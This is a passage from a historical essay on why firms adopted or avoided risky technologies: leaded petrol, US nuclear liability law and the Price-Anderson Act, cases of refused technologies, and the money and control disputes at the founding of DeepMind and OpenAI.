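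Supply was the main difficulty with ethanol. American distillers made about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol in 1921, when motorists wanted about 8.3 billion gallons of petrol. A 20% blend would have needed more than sixteen times that output. The chemical company Du Pont had estimated that replacing petrol entirely would take 50–60% of the country's grain and sugar, so a 20% blend might have taken 10–12%, a large amount but not an impossible one. Prohibition added to the difficulty because a fuel distillery could also supply drinkers.

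Ethanol was one of several alternatives to lead. Benzene blends were on sale, and Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey (now part of ExxonMobil) privately rated them equal or superior to Ethyl in 1925. Better refining could raise petrol's octane rating, the measure of its resistance to knock, by 20 to 30 points, compared with about 9 for the usual dose of lead. In late 1924 a German firm showed Kettering an iron compound that cost less than lead and was practically non-poisonous. He was excited until he tried it in a Buick and suspected that it caused engine wear. The firm denied this and sold the compound in Europe.

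Nobody could own alcohol itself, and anyone with a still could make it. The Nation's *The Secret History of Lead* (2000) argues that GM dropped ethanol because it "couldn't be patented" and so offered no profit, which is too simple if taken literally, because Midgley had tried to patent a blend. Tetraethyl lead gave its owners much more control. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ethyl Gasoline Corporation et al. v. United States* (1940) lists patents on the fluid, on petrol containing it and on the method of burning that petrol in an engine. Ethyl, a company owned by GM and Standard Oil, held these patents. It licensed 123 refiners, who sold 88% of the country's petrol, and allowed them to supply only wholesalers it had approved.

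Ethyl used this power to keep out wholesalers who cut prices. It defended the licences partly as a way to enforce health rules, but the court held that Ethyl could protect public health without them and that the licensing system broke antitrust law.

The clearest evidence of what the inventors expected to earn is a letter from Midgley to Kettering of 2 March 1923. Midgley thought they could count on at least 20% of the petrol sold in the country, "at three cent gross to us from each gallon". Based on Kovarik's figures for total sales, which range from six to eight billion gallons a year, they would gross $36–48 million annually. The fluid cost less than a cent per gallon treated. Kovarik's calculation that the gross reached almost $300 million within a decade is probably much too high, because it assumes three cents on every leaded gallon. By 1939 some 94% of leaded petrol was regular grade,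 which contained about two-fifths as much fluid as premium.

Historians disagree about how far the money explains the choice. Older accounts treat the discovery as a triumph of systematic research. Kovarik found an earlier motive in a confidential 1936 Du Pont history, which states that GM wanted to protect itself against an oil shortage. Lead was to serve until the oil ran out, when high-compression engines would be easier to switch to ethanol. Alan Loeb, a former government lawyer quoted in The Nation, argues that by 1923 GM mainly wanted faster cars to sell. The laboratory notebooks and Ethyl's board minutes are not in any public archive, so these accounts are hard to test against each other.

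Profit seems to explain why the partners stayed with lead better than it explains why Midgley went looking for it. Patents were part of lead's appeal, but it was also cheap for refiners. *United States v. Ethyl Gasoline Corporation* (1939), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, records that there were other ways to raise octane, but that most refiners found the fluid economical. It was economical partly because refiners did not have to pay for the lead it put in the air.

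### Deaths at the plants

The partners knew that pure tetraethyl lead was dangerous. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont described it to his brother Irénée, who ran Du Pont, as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin". Du Pont owned about a third of GM and agreed to make the fluid at Deepwater, New Jersey. Irénée ordered his technical director to treat the plant "like a war order", because each day saved was a day's advantage over possible competition. GM controlled the rights to tetraethyl lead, so he most likely meant competition from other remedies for knock.

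Workers at Du Pont's Deepwater plant called it the "House of Butterflies" because men with lead poisoning hallucinated insects. The historians Rosner and Markowitz write in *A 'Gift of God'?* that the *New York Times* found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning there in two years. Three men died in 1924 as Du Pont increased production to meet demand.

Standard Oil meanwhile built its own plant at Bayway, New Jersey, in under three months. It used a hotter process that saved a fraction of a cent per gallon of petrol. Men opened the reactor by hand and shovelled out the steaming residue. Du Pont engineers who visited in September 1924 were "greatly shocked", but Standard ignored their warnings. In late October five of the 49 workers died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked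 too hard". Du Pont had its own reputation to protect when it criticised Standard. The enclosed plant it built for the same process killed four more men early in 1925.

Counts of the dead vary. Kovarik's 1994 paper lists five deaths at Bayway, eight at Deepwater and two at GM's works in Dayton, or 15 in all. Du Pont's 1936 history gives 17, and Kovarik's later article gives higher figures for Bayway and Deepwater.

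New Jersey shut the Bayway plant. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. Yet GM's president, Alfred Sloan, wrote in November that the partners had known everything the accident revealed months before, and that logically they should change nothing.

### The 1925 conference and the committee

The partners had put leaded petrol on sale without studying its effect on the public. When the Surgeon General asked about exhaust fumes in December 1922, Midgley replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken" but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. The contract barred progress reports to the press, and Ethyl later obtained the right to approve anything the bureau published. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the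 bureau announced that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote". Harvard scientists objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up.

Emery Hayhurst, a respected state health official who was secretly a consultant to Ethyl, then supported the claim of "complete safety" in an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Rosner (2026), in *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us*, adds that Hayhurst sat on the journal's editorial committee. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lead cases, but Hayhurst had signed a letter as Ethyl's consultant, which is strong evidence that he worked for the company.

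On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought more than a hundred people to Washington to discuss the additive. Howard called it an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the makers to prove it harmless before selling it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

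Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of scientists. It had seven months, and its study covered 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 |

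The study found some damage to red blood cells among the exposed men but no outright lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban if suitable regulations controlled the fuel, and sales resumed. Its members knew the evidence was weak because it covered only 134 exposed men over two years at most, and they warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. They urged Congress to pay for continued government research.

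That research did not happen. Instead, Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, continued the work with industry funding and dominated the field for forty years. He taught that lead in the body was natural and that levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood did not harm adults.

### What Midgley believed

Midgley had personal reason to take the danger seriously, because his own product had poisoned him. By January 1923 his lungs were so affected that he cancelled his lectures and left for Florida. A few weeks earlier he had written that laboratory staff might get "a slight case of painter's colic", a symptom of lead poisoning, and that this was nothing to worry about. While recovering in Miami he called it "almost impossible" for the fuel to poison the public. He wrote the letter about three cents a gallon during the same stay. After the Bayway deaths, he washed his hands in the fluid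 in front of reporters.

Midgley would hardly have done that if he had only wanted the money. He seems to have sincerely believed that lead poisoning was a passing illness that careful workers could avoid, because he had recovered from it himself and nobody could yet measure slow damage to a child's brain. But he also had a strong financial reason not to look further, and he had never tested his belief that the streets would be safe.

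His statements about alternatives are much harder to excuse. In April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could do the job. This contradicts his own record, since he had applied for a patent on alcohol fuel and driven on a 30% blend. He may have meant that nothing else worked as cheaply in such small doses, but he did not say that when cities were deciding whether to ban his product.

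### How the harm came to light

The first serious challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth and found that lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the northern hemisphere's air held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Industry had created the lead level that Kehoe had treated as natural. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected milk teeth, which retain lead from past exposure, from about 2,500 children. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as family background.

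The first large cut in American lead use came partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers planned to use the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required 90% reductions in three other exhaust pollutants. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a stake in the lead additive. Ethyl sued to stop the government's limits on lead and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976, holding that regulators could act without proof of actual harm.

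American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams by 1986, and a ban on road use took effect in 1996. Young children's average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Poorer countries took longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, though some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

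Estimates of the total damage are large and uncertain. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 each on average. They had to infer exposure from petrol use for people born before national blood surveys began in 1976. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated in 2023 that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke worldwide in 2019, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million. The Global Burden of Disease study's figure for that year had been about 900,000. Both death estimates cover lead from every source, including paint and batteries, and nobody knows what share petrol caused.

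### Why the sellers did not pay

GM, Standard Oil and Du Pont were among the richest companies in the world, so they were not judgment-proof. But they were protected because r, the chance that a court or regulator makes a firm pay, was very low. A child who lost three IQ points had no symptom to show a doctor, and even lead poisoning with symptoms often looks like other illnesses, according to The Nation. The child might also have swallowed lead from paint, and the lead in the air came from millions of cars burning many companies' petrol.

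The World Bank estimated that the health benefits of removing lead from petrol were more than ten times the cost. Suppose a refiner could replace lead for 1 cent a gallon and each leaded gallon did 10 cents of harm. Liability would make the refiner switch only if victims could recover more than a tenth of their losses, and for decades actual victims recovered almost nothing.

Customers had little reason to put pressure on the firms either. Drivers got extra power from leaded petrol, while the harm fell mostly on other people's children. Notices on the pumps warned that the petrol contained lead, but a driver who paid more to avoid it would still have breathed everyone else's exhaust.

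The deaths at Bayway were easy to trace because five men died within days in one building, and the state closed it within weeks. The far larger harm in the streets was harder to trace and continued for another half-century. By the time Ethyl and Du Pont faced a class action over lead in Maryland, around 2000, GM and Standard Oil had been out of the business for nearly forty years, and their shareholders had long since received the profits. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, criticises this outcome in companies that sell harmful products.

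## Nuclear power and other technologies that profit did not carry through, 1954 to the present

A reactor accident would have an obvious source, unlike the lead in a child's blood, which nobody could trace to a particular seller. The American companies best placed to build reactors in the 1950s expected lawsuits if one failed, and they hesitated while the federal government urged them to build. Until 1954 the government owned every reactor in the country. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own them under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to both promote and regulate the new industry.

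A power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine much like the one in a coal plant. It costs more to build than a coal plant but less to fuel. Most utilities had little interest in reactors, according to a history of the 1960s by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in the 1970s. Demand for electricity had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities had met it by steadily improving plants that burned cheap, abundant fuels. Reactors were expensive, and nobody knew how reliable or safe they would be.

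Democrats in Congress wanted nuclear power because they feared that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee spoke of "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". The Eisenhower administration also wanted nuclear power, but preferred private companies to build the plants. Public money had already paid for much of the technology. Westinghouse learned to build reactors on the navy's submarine programme, and General Electric (GE) gained experience running the government's plutonium reactors. The AEC subsidised small demonstration plants and enriched the uranium. In 1963 one observer mocked the industry for its deference to the AEC.

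The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1964 only 339 of its roughly 7,000 employees worked on regulation. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, had worried in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1956 the AEC approved construction of an experimental reactor, although its safety advisers had been more cautious about it than its staff. Congress responded the next year by requiring the advisers to review every nuclear power plant and publish their recommendations.

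### The liability problem

Francis McCune, who ran GE's atomic business, told Congress in 1954 that the damage from an accident could "exceed the corporate assets of any given contractor or insurance company". The decision formula implies that a firm with few assets could have ignored this danger, because it would lose only what it owned. But GE had large assets, and would have risked its business in turbines, switchgear and transformers on a product that had yet to earn anything. Shavell's inequality also assumes that a firm is indifferent to risk, and few directors would be indifferent to a small chance of losing the whole company.

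Private insurance could not fully cover the risk of a reactor accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the 1950s, ten insurance executives studied the AEC's records in 1955 and concluded that the potential catastrophe, though unlikely, was worse than anything then known in industry. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. They formed three pools to offer $60–65 million for each nuclear plant, but Time (1957) reported that reactor developers still thought this was too little.

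The companies had an interest in exaggerating their fears to get government help. Chet Holifield, a California congressman, said that firms which had beaten "tom-toms" for private nuclear power were now hesitating and asking the government for an incentive. The president of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor. In mid-March 1956, after two congressmen had introduced bills that month to relieve reactor owners of liability, he said the company would build the reactor but not fuel it until somebody solved the insurance problem. This looks partly like bargaining. But the insurers were risking their own money, and they too refused to cover more than a small fraction of the possible loss.

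### The Price-Anderson Act and the 1957 accident study

Congress decided that plant owners would buy the available private insurance and the government would cover a further $500 million of claims. The AEC had wanted to offer unlimited cover because nobody knew how bad an accident might be. James Ramey, staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, proposed $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance man who chaired the committee, agreed because he doubted that Congress would approve unlimited cover. The committee kept the $500 million figure after the AEC estimated that a complete release of radioactive material from a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, a size already on order, could do $180–900 million of property damage.

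Anderson also asked for a fuller study of accidents. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced it in 1957, and it became known by its report number, WASH-740. According to the abstract of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, the study assumed a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat in a typical location. In the worst case, the cooling system and the emergency cooling both failed, and the containment building did not hold. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) reports an estimate of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage for this case. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds 43,000 injuries. The property damage alone was more than twelve times the total cover Congress was proposing.

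The AEC polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million for each year a reactor ran. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. An update in 1964–65 estimated worse consequences, up to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, because reactors had grown. A contractor working from the little operating experience available could say only that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 for each year a reactor ran. Another method implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

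WASH-740 showed that the companies had reason for their fear, though it did not cause their hesitation, which McCune had voiced three years earlier. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957, protected a reactor's designers, builders and suppliers as well as its operator, so GE no longer had to risk the rest of its business.

Congress has since changed who provides the money. A 1975 amendment made reactor owners promise to contribute after an accident at any plant, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By November 1982 there were enough large reactors for the promised contributions and private insurance together to exceed the original limit, and the government's cover for large operating reactors ended. The figures for the current sums are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's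 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million per plant | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | $500 million from the government | Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, $15 billion in all |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | $15.5 billion, or over $16 billion with a 5% surcharge |

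The Act now runs to the end of 2065. If damages exceed the limit, Congress has to decide whether to pay more. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes that the law does not specify where the money would come from.

### Subsidy or compensation

In 1956 Holifield dissented from his committee's reports on the bill because he thought it would let companies take undue risks with other people's lives. He argued that if "hardheaded" insurers would not cover a reactor in full, the government should build the first reactors itself at isolated sites. AIER (2026), an American free-market institute, also objects to the Act. It wants Congress to repeal the Act, end federal grants, tax preferences and research spending for nuclear power, and leave safety and insurance to private firms.

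Arceneaux and colleagues reply that the Act has met its aims at "negligible cost to the public". The worst American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, half of what they had available. They did not wait for a court to decide who was at fault before paying living expenses to families who had left the area. No accident has used up the first layer of cover.

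Victims may well do better with the Act than without it. A utility that lost its main plant in an accident might go bankrupt, leaving victims with little beyond its private insurance, and some public-interest groups supported the Act in the 1980s for that reason. But a compensation fund does not require a cap on liability. The cap protects owners who could pay more, because victims cannot collect above the limit from even the richest company.

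The value of that protection depends on the chance of an accident, so people who disagreed about safety were bound to disagree about the size of the subsidy. In 1957 the government planned to charge $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts, or $15,000 for the reactor in the Brookhaven study. Suppose an accident would use up the whole $500 million of government cover. If the chance of an accident was one in a million a year, a fair price would have been $500, and the owner was paying 30 times that. If the chance was one in 500, a fair price would have been $1 million, and the owner was paying 1.5% of it. The owner paid nothing for harm above the limit, which was $6.4 billion in the worst case. That was a further subsidy of about $6,400 a year per reactor on the first estimate and about $13 million on the second. The second figure is surely too high, because most major accidents would be much milder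 than the study's worst case.

"Negligible cost" therefore fairly describes what taxpayers have paid so far, but not the risk people still carry. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, over twelve times the present American limit. American regulators consider such an accident unlikely in the United States, but they accept that damage from some conceivable accidents would exceed the limit.

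The second layer also weakens an owner's reason to be careful. If an accident did $10 billion of harm to the public, private insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the country's 95 reactors would owe $100 million per reactor. The company at fault would pay about 1% of the total for each reactor it owned. It would still lose its plant, which is a strong reason to be careful. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, far more than the claims from outsiders. Every owner also has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own body to enforce common standards.

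### Selling reactors at a loss

Removing the liability problem produced few reactor orders. In 1962 utilities still expected a reactor to cost more than a coal plant, and the AEC did not want to subsidise large reactors. According to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), Congress then set aside $20 million, which helped Westinghouse sell two reactors at about $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy. Coal plants cost $110–160 per kilowatt.

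GE had not sold a reactor since 1961. In 1963 it won a bidding war for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey by offering a "turnkey" contract, under which it would design, build and license the 515-megawatt plant for a fixed $66 million and hand it over ready to run. At Westinghouse's price per kilowatt, the plant would have cost about $93 million. GE expected to lose money on the contract. Oyster Creek was the first American reactor that a utility chose because it looked cheaper than coal.

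Westinghouse copied GE's offer of turnkey plants, and the two companies sold a dozen in three years. Coal suppliers cut their prices in response, so the reactor makers had to underbid them as well as each other. Both gave up turnkey contracts in 1966, after losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. One GE official admitted that the company's finances would be slow to recover.

GE took the loss on Oyster Creek deliberately, as an investment in a market that its chairman believed would be enormous. But the size of the companies' total losses suggests that they also misjudged what reactors cost to build. Their engineers were designing plants of 500 to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run one much larger than 200. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest American power companies, warned at the time that GE's price rested on extrapolation and unusually fierce competition, and that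 the forecasts of the plant's running costs were too optimistic.

The buyers were not reckless, given what they knew. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) credits turnkey pricing with reducing their uncertainty about nuclear power. A utility that signed a turnkey contract passed the risk of high building costs to the manufacturer, and the Price-Anderson Act had already limited its risk from an accident. But later buyers took the low prices as evidence of what reactors cost. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967, mostly without a fixed price. The AEC predicted that nuclear plants would supply half the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has since settled at about a fifth.

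By 1976 new reactors cost $560 per kilowatt, up from a reported $150 or so at the start of the decade. The earlier figure is too low because it leaves out the manufacturers' losses, but costs clearly rose much faster than general inflation. Montgomery and Quirk blame shortages of parts, labour and licensing staff for most of the increase before 1970. For the increase after 1970, they put more weight on opponents who intervened in licensing and won environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. In 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered. The decline therefore began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though no new orders followed the accident for decades. In all, the industry cancelled about 120 reactors, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*.

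Utility boards now faced a financial risk that a liability cap could not remove. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) describes their choice as whether to spend $2–3 billion over 12 to 14 years on a plant that might never be able to operate.

### Three refused technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used nuclear power as one of three test cases for whether people can turn down a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. That excludes a firm that gives up a product because it might lose money or injure its own staff. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated the cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the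 estimates:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
| Human challenge trials for covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards gain little by approving research and take the blame if it goes wrong |

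AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the findings, estimates that avoiding nuclear power costs tens of billions of dollars a year in some places. Its estimate of the loss from not using challenge trials is vaguer, at "many thousands of lives". Both are order-of-magnitude guesses.

Its main finding is that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. A drug company that broke medical ethics rules would risk being fined, losing its reputation and perhaps going out of business. Scientists have particular influence early on, when officials and the public rely on them to say what is acceptable. Refusing to use a technology also slows its improvement, because builders learn by building. The technology then stays expensive and unproven, which makes it easier to refuse again.

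AI Impacts acknowledges that its main doubt is whether anyone could have captured the value. Geoengineering is hardly a temptation for private firms. The usual proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year. Everyone on Earth would share the cooling, so a company couldn't charge for it. A large country has more reason to try, since even 1% of the estimated benefit would be worth $10–100 billion a year, enough to cover the whole cost. But most of that benefit lies decades ahead, and the particles would take effect within months or years, so a government loses little by waiting.

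The lack of research on geoengineering before 2006 is better evidence of restraint. Climate scientists treated the subject as close to taboo until that year, when the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. The norm had evidently kept many scientists from doing work they were willing to do, but one prominent person was enough to weaken it.

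In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Most of the benefit would have gone to people who avoided infection. Pfizer and Moderna would have sold many of the same doses a little earlier, although cheaper or quicker trials have commercial value and a lead over rivals might have been worth something. Researchers had already run at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and they ran one for covid after regulators had approved several vaccines. Caution seems to have determined the timing, but firms also seem to have had little profit to gain from earlier trials.

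Nuclear power is the strongest of the three cases, because companies had built reactors and expected to earn money from them. In the United States, it is hard to separate caution from cost. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to safety regulation, whereas Montgomery and Quirk's history lists supply shortages, weak demand and difficulty raising money among the causes. Utilities cancelled plants because they had become too expensive, and public fear was one reason for the expense. The role of caution is much clearer in Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors. The owners had already paid to build them and fuel was cheap, so construction costs cannot explain the closures.

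Such refusals were not necessarily safer, because coal plants kept running in place of reactors. AI Impacts estimates that doing without nuclear power causes thousands of deaths a year. These deaths are an external harm, since coal smoke kills people who never agreed to breathe it.

AI Impacts also lists cases it has not yet investigated, including chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons might be a better test of whether restraint can overcome profit, because manufacturers were already selling them successfully when governments began to restrict them.

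### How common restraint is

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that societies turn down promising technologies more often than people suppose. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. American planners gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima was never built.

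Maas thinks we overlook such cases because we remember dangerous weapons that exist more readily than ones nobody built. When people do notice an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to finish it. Some decisions also leave no public record. All of this would make restraint look rarer than it is.

One objection is that many of the abandoned projects were poor investments anyway. Maas concedes that some sponsors stopped because a project seemed unworkable, too costly or redundant, others because of political instability or bureaucratic infighting, and only a few out of genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. Cost as well as danger counted against the nuclear aircraft. Most of the military projects had only one possible customer, the state that cancelled them, so they reveal little about what happens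 when a firm can sell a dangerous product to anyone who wants it.

Other technologies on the list were only delayed. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Electric cars held as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s before drivers abandoned them, and they are now widely sold again. A delay of several decades can matter a great deal to the people who would have lived with the technology, but it is weaker evidence that a society can refuse a technology permanently.

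American nuclear power may also turn out to have been only delayed. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* reports that new plants have broad public support for the first time in over half a century, as data centres and factories moving back to the country raise demand for electricity. So far, most of the interest has been in restarting closed reactors and developing small ones. Much of the support is again coming from the government. Congress passed new subsidies in 2022, and the Trump administration has been adding grants, guarantees and executive orders.

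## Why the leading AI companies were founded, 2010–2022

General Electric and Westinghouse sold their first big reactors at a loss because they expected to sell many more. Three leading AI companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, started without a product, and their founders had much less idea of what they would sell. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to develop the same kind of technology. Some of the three companies' founders had already said that AGI might kill everyone.

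A lawsuit between OpenAI's founders has made public many of their emails and a private journal, so the evidence about motive is better for OpenAI than for the other two companies. However, the litigants selected much of this material to help their own cases.

### DeepMind and the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. In a 2011 interview, Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, quote the interview in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

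The technology journalist Brian Merchant writes in a report for the AI Now Institute that Hassabis met Elon Musk in 2012 and told him about the risks of AI. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind. When Google offered to buy the company, Musk tried to talk Hassabis out of selling, but Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $500 million. Hassabis later explained that Google had far more computing power and that he would no longer have to spend his time raising money.

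DeepMind had no product to sell and lost money every year until 2020, when most of its income came from other parts of Google's parent company. But in the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were competing to buy AI start-ups and hire their researchers, so the founders and early investors of a company like DeepMind could hope to get rich without finding customers if a large company wanted the team.

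### OpenAI as a nonprofit

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, who had fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether machines might destroy humanity. Page had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

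*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders thought about money from the beginning. In his first email, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later he suggested paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. He thought this would reduce the conflict between making money and being careful.

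OpenAI launched in December 2015. The founding researchers had accepted salaries of $175,000, and Altman added $100,000 to each because he had heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counter-offers. Even with the increase, several gave up a lot of money to join, including one whom Facebook had verbally offered about $1.25 million a year.

In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. He had insisted that OpenAI announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's budget, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to an OpenAI blog post described by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and everyone else gave it over $90 million, which together made up roughly a seventh of the announced sum. Because these were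 donations to a nonprofit, they gave the donors no share of any profit.

### The argument over money and control, 2017–2018

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that engineers had learned to combine hundreds of chips in one large experiment. Until then, Google's extra computers had only let it run more experiments at once, and an academic laboratory could keep up. Now a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as many machines to be competitive. In July he asked to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, but that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

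These figures led the founders to discuss turning OpenAI into a company. OpenAI (2024) published the figures, along with other letters, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. He also forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, calling it "another reason to change course". The rival in the founders' 2015 letters had been Google, so the argument about China came later.

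The talks failed over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the company and the job of chief executive. OpenAI says he told them he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 15 September 2017 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Five days later Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that they could not accept a structure that might give one person absolute control over AGI. They also admitted that during the negotiation they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and had not pushed on control because their own shares looked good enough.

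Musk ended the discussions that day. He later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. He left the board in February 2018, after telling his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

OpenAI says it changed its structure because it needed more capital than donors would give. This was probably true in the long run. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that wealthy people had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. But the need was less urgent than OpenAI's account suggests. Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. OpenAI made the change because it expected to need billions later and wanted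 to keep up with Google.

### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with cheap computing since 2016 but was not impressed by its early work. By January 2018, one Microsoft executive was struggling to find colleagues who would sponsor a larger deal, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. Another, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI). Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reports that the executives were still eager to keep OpenAI away from Amazon, a rival seller of computing.

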